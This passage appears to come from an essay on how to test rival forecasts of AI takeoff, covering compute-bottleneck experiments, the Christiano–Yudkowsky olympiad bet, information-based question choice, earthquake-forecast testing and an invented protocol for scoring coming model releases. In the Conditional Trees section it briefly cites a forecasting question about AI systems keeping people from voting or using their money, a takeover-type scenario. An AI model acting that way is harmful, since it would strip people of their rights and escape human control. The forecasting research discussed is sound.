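No single metric is enough, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A rise in internal AI use followed by faster efficiency gains at a fixed scale would be better evidence of feedback than either change alone. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for some sensitive metrics, including the division of compute. Governments could then use evidence that companies would redact from a public report.

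Outsiders can measure some gains at fixed computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With the same computing budget, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Repeating the study every year could reveal an acceleration, but only in published methods and at a scale far below that of leading models.

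Past data are much less useful for measuring the bottleneck, because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analyzed data from four AI companies and found that labor could easily replace computing power under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all under another that accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of leading models. Anson Ho and Whitfill have argued that researchers therefore need to test the bottleneck experimentally.

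To distinguish the models, a company could randomly cut some research teams' computing power to a quarter and independently vary how much AI help each team receives. If there is no ceiling on how much additional labor can multiply output at fixed computing power, the cut halves research output whether or not a team has AI help. With a ceiling of 2, the cut reduces output by 60% for teams without AI help and by 73% for teams whose labor AI has multiplied tenfold. A larger percentage loss among the teams with the most AI help would therefore be evidence of a bottleneck. The company would need to repeat the experiment at several scales, since small experiments can miss algorithms that help only in large training runs.

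## How can a test be fixed before the data arrive?

After a surprising result, most forecasters can find a reason why their model allowed for it. A prospective test prevents this, because rivals commit to their forecasts before the data arrive. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried one on a small part of their dispute about takeoff.

### The olympiad bet

In a discussion in November 2021, Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for high school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave 16% or more. The AI had to be built before that year's contest. In February 2022, Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, along with the changes of mind that a gold medal would bring. For example, he would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps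 50%.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. The result favors Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now give that view a probability of 67%. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor.

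Announcing an update in advance also lets readers check it against conservation of expected evidence. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold, which would raise his probability from 30% to 50%, so he should have planned to lower it to about 28% if no AI won.

The bet revealed little about takeoff, as Christiano had warned. He called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and the two had failed to find a disagreement about anything more central that would resolve in time. The medal was also weak evidence of progress in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. With a more typical set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or shown a new ability. Before the contest,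 Epoch AI had discussed what different results would mean in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, so it had less room to reinterpret the medal afterwards.

The wording of the bet also caused trouble. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of a capability that existed by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano was still clarifying this in the comments on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They based the bet on an existing challenge that also required developers to make the AI public before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky objected to. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who described the company's winner as an experimental model, so its performance would have counted as a failure under that condition.

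Christiano was more careful with a second forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He committed to a rule for choosing that problem. It would normally be number 6, but it would be number 3 if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved number 6, an algebra problem. Number 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected number 3, which AlphaProof had not solved.

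Other forecasters thought the gold medal even less likely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters," people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the medal a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast over the superforecasters' by about 7 to 1.

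Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence because rapid progress in language models was a common cause of all four outcomes. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with people's estimates of long-term risk. A good record on short-term questions is therefore a poor guide to whose view of takeoff to trust, unless people with different views of takeoff would answer those questions differently.

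### Choosing questions by expected information

Before asking a question, a forecaster can calculate how much the answer is likely to change their beliefs. For each possible answer, the change is

Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability),

where the sum runs over the rival hypotheses. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the bit. The expected information is the average change over all possible answers, weighted by how probable each answer is.

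Suppose a forecaster trusts Christiano and Yudkowsky equally. The chance of a gold medal is then 12%, the average of their two figures. A gold medal would raise the forecaster's confidence in Yudkowsky from 50% to 67%, a change of 0.082 bits. The chance of no gold medal is 88%, and that result would lower the forecaster's confidence in Yudkowsky to 48%, a change of 0.0015 bits. The expected information is 0.12 × 0.082 + 0.88 × 0.0015, or about 0.011 bits. Learning for certain which of the two was right would provide one bit.

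The table compares the bet with two invented questions.

| Question | Probability under the first view | Probability under the second view | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 16% | 8% | 0.011 bits |
| Invented question with sharp disagreement | 80% | 20% | 0.278 bits |
| Invented question about a rare event | 1% | 0.01% | 0.005 bits |

The second question is worth 25 times as much as the bet. The rare event would have a likelihood ratio of 100 if it happened, but it probably won't, so asking about it is worth less than half as much as the bet. Forecasters who want to compare views of takeoff within a year or two would therefore do better to ask mainly about results that are likely under one view but not under another, rather than about enormous jumps.

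*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding better forecasting questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. A "conditional tree" is a diagram of such events, with the revised estimate at the end of each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

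Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, first spending about a minute on each and later about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what share of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer to each question should remove. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from two forecasting websites.

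Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The best one asked whether AI systems would, for example, keep large numbers of people from voting or using their money. It removed an average of 3.55% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.27% for a popular question about a Turing test. Among questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven, but there were so few raters that this could have been chance.

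The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interviews, because the same superforecasters had helped choose most of the 13 questions from the original 75. One enthusiastic rater also accounted for much of the top 2030 question's score. The study measured how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually change them when the answers arrive. But popularity is clearly a poor way to choose questions, since several of the popular ones scored almost zero.

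McCaslin and her co-authors also define the "value of discrimination" as how much an answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. This is the better measure for rival takeoff models, because an answer can greatly change both people's forecasts and still leave them as far apart as before.

### How seismologists test rival forecasts

Seismologists have run prospective tests on a much larger scale. For the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment, research groups submitted forecasts for California before January 1, 2006, then waited five years. The organizers divided the region into 7,682 cells, each about 10 kilometers across, and magnitudes from 4.95 upward into 41 ranges. Each group had to state how many earthquakes it expected in every magnitude range in every cell it covered. The organizers also chose the earthquake catalogue and the scoring methods in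 advance. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the experiment tested 17 forecasts against 31 earthquakes.

If a forecast's expected number of earthquakes in a cell is λ and they occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly n as λⁿe^(−λ)/n!. Multiplying these chances over all the cells gives the likelihood of the whole record under that forecast. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) describes further tests that check the number, places and magnitudes separately. A forecast of 20 earthquakes would fail the number test if 31 occurred, because the chance of 31 or more under that forecast is only about 1.3%.

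The winner can depend on the scoring method. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011), in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts*, compared seven forecasts for the 22 cells where earthquakes occurred. These were the top three by average probability:

| Forecast by | Cells where it gave the highest probability | Average probability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
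| Holliday and colleagues | 8 | 2.5% | −123 |
| Wiemer and Schorlemmer | 6 | 2.7% | −129 |
| Helmstetter and colleagues | 4 | 2.8% | −114 |

Wiemer and Schorlemmer's forecast did well in most places but gave one of the 22 cells a probability of about 1 in 6 million. That cell accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between their log-likelihood and the best one. A likelihood score heavily penalizes a forecast for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. This is useful in a test of jumps, where overconfidence is the main danger, but it also means that one careless probability can give an otherwise good forecast a poor score.

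The largest earthquake in the test was a magnitude 7.2 in April 2010, and Lee and his co-authors linked 16 of the other 30 to it. Half of the 16 were aftershocks, and half belonged to an earlier swarm nearby. If every earthquake had counted separately, this cluster would have supplied more than half of the evidence, so the researchers counted each cell only once, however many earthquakes it had. AI forecasters need a similar rule for models that benefit from the same new training method.

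Zechar and his co-authors also ranked the Helmstetter forecast first, with or without aftershocks. It assumes that larger earthquakes will strike where small ones have been common. But when Strader and colleagues tested the same forecasts on the next five years, it and several others that had passed the number test the first time predicted too many earthquakes. The first five years had been enough to show where earthquakes were likely, but too short to establish how often they happen.

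RELM led to a permanent program, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which had tested more than 400 models and model versions by 2018. Many run on CSEP's own computers, so their developers cannot adjust them during a test. Frequent updating proved essential after a giant earthquake. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) reports that one-year forecasts for Japan became meaningless after the Tohoku earthquake, because the earthquakes it triggered outnumbered all others.

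In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (2026), Bayona, Serafini and colleagues evaluated 11 years of CSEP's daily forecasts. Only two of 21 models passed a test of the total number of earthquakes when the test assumed a Poisson distribution, but 20 passed when it assumed a wider distribution that allows for clustering. The wider distribution is more realistic, but it also makes the test easier to pass. An analyst who chose between the two after seeing the data could have passed or failed most of the models, so the assumed amount of scatter has to be part of the forecast.

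Every model predicted too few earthquakes for the days when four of the largest sequences began. For most models, forecasts recovered within days, once the first earthquakes were in their data. These models are good at forecasting what follows a large event, but not the event itself. Forecasts of AI progress could show the same pattern, so a test should record separately how well each forecaster predicted a jump and how well they predicted the releases after it.

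### Two limits on scoring extremes

Grading forecasters only on the extreme events that happened rewards those who always warn. Journalists and officials make this mistake when they look for the people who predicted a disaster after it happens. In 2017, the statistician Sebastian Lerch and his colleagues called this problem the "forecaster's dilemma." Suppose that five of 100 AI releases are jumps. One forecaster gives every release a 90% chance of being a jump, and another gives every release 5%. On the five jumps alone, the first has an average squared error of 0.01 and the second 0.90. Over all 100 releases, the first has an average squared error of 0.77 and the second 0.05.

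The remedy is to score every case the test covers, including the uneventful ones. A score can still give more weight to large values, as long as it also penalizes false alarms. Ranking the tournament's experts above its superforecasters because of four surprising AI results risks the same mistake of scoring only the eventful cases.

Even with every case included, average scores can't reliably show whether a forecast has the correct tail. Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved in 2019 that this holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning every score that rewards people for stating their honest probabilities. Under any such rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one.

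For example, suppose gains follow a thin-tailed distribution, and one forecaster uses exactly that distribution. A rival uses the same distribution but gives each gain a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from a distribution with an infinite mean. The two forecasts have very different tails, but after 100 releases the likelihood ratio against the rival can be at most 1.001^100, or about 1.1.

In a test of AI forecasts, forecasters should give the probability of passing particular thresholds that a model might reach within a year. The results can show who is better at predicting ten-point gains, but the probability of a hundred-point gain will still depend on assumptions about the tail that can't be checked with any realistic number of model releases.

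### A protocol for the next two releases

The choices below would make a test of this kind possible. All the entries are invented.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric and version | The public ECI, calculated with the list of benchmarks in use on December 31, 2026 |
| Old trend line | 170 on January 1, 2027, rising 15 points a year |
| Which models count | The next two that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google presents as its most capable, released at least two months apart |
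| Unreleased models | Excluded until any paying customer can use them |
| Which score counts | The first one Epoch AI publishes within 60 days of release |
| Deadline | December 31, 2027 |

The rule for which models count doesn't depend on their scores, so a return to the old trend line would show up in the results. The rule also excludes smaller models such as Claude Opus 4.7, which misled forecasters in April 2026.

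Excluding unreleased models would have left out Claude Mythos Preview, the most surprising model of that spring, but including them would let developers choose which internal results to reveal. Either rule can work if forecasters agree on it beforehand, and they could record unreleased models in a separate test.

Next, each rival view needs a probability for every range of scores. The ranges must cover all possible results, and the probabilities should already allow for measurement error. Here the three views are steady growth, occasional lumps, and feedback from AI research, with no attempt to separate strong feedback from feedback that will meet a bottleneck, since the two predict much the same for the next few months. A forecaster who begins with equal confidence in all three can calculate every update in advance. These are invented figures for the first release:

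| Score compared with the old line | Steady | Lumps | Feedback | Updated beliefs, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 points above, or below | 90% | 70% | 40% | 45%, 35%, 20% |
| 3 to 8 points above | 9% | 15% | 50% | 12%, 20%, 68% |
| More than 8 points above | 1% | 15% | 10% | 4%, 58%, 38% |

The expected information is about 0.17 bits, nearly 16 times that of the olympiad bet. The largest jump favors lumps over feedback here, because feedback should build up gradually.

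Forecasts for the second release have to depend on the first result, since a lump that has already happened should still be visible. The forecaster therefore needs three more tables, one for each row above. If the first score was 3 to 8 points above the line, the table for the second might be:

| Score compared with the old line | Steady | Lumps | Feedback | Updated beliefs, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
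| Less than 3 points above, or below | 90% | 25% | 10% | 48%, 22%, 30% |
| 3 to 8 points above | 9% | 60% | 40% | 3%, 30%, 67% |
| More than 8 points above | 1% | 15% | 50% | Under 1%, 8%, 91% |

In the middle row, the second result hardly changes the forecaster's confidence in feedback. With the table, they committed in advance to treating this result as neutral between feedback and all other explanations, even though they might later be tempted to call it confirmation.

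### What if the metric stops working?

One objection is that AI metrics don't last long enough for such a test. Models reach the top of a benchmark, as Mythos Preview nearly did with METR's tasks. Or developers start training for the benchmark, whereas earthquakes don't respond to how seismologists measure them.

Saturation is the easier problem, because forecasters can agree in advance on what counts as a failed measurement. They might agree to discard a result if Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score is more than 8 points wide, and choose a harder backup test. Without such a rule, someone could mistake a score held down by easy benchmarks for a return to the old trend.

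It is harder to detect whether developers trained for the test. New problems help because nobody can train on questions that don't exist yet. The olympiad has new problems every year, but their difficulty varies, and the unusual mix in 2025 made the gold medal hard to interpret. A fixed set of private tasks varies less in difficulty but can leak. Using one test of each kind would at least show when a gain appears only on the familiar benchmarks.

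Forecasters can also include the risk of training for the benchmarks in their probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such training would put the first model 3 to 8 points above the line even if underlying progress was steady or lumpy. The probability of a score in that range rises from 9% to about 27% under steady progress and from 15% to 32% under lumpy progress. If the probability under feedback stays at 50%, a score in that range raises confidence in feedback only to 46%, instead of 68%. A forecaster who thinks developers are likely to train for the metric should therefore announce a smaller update before the score is known.
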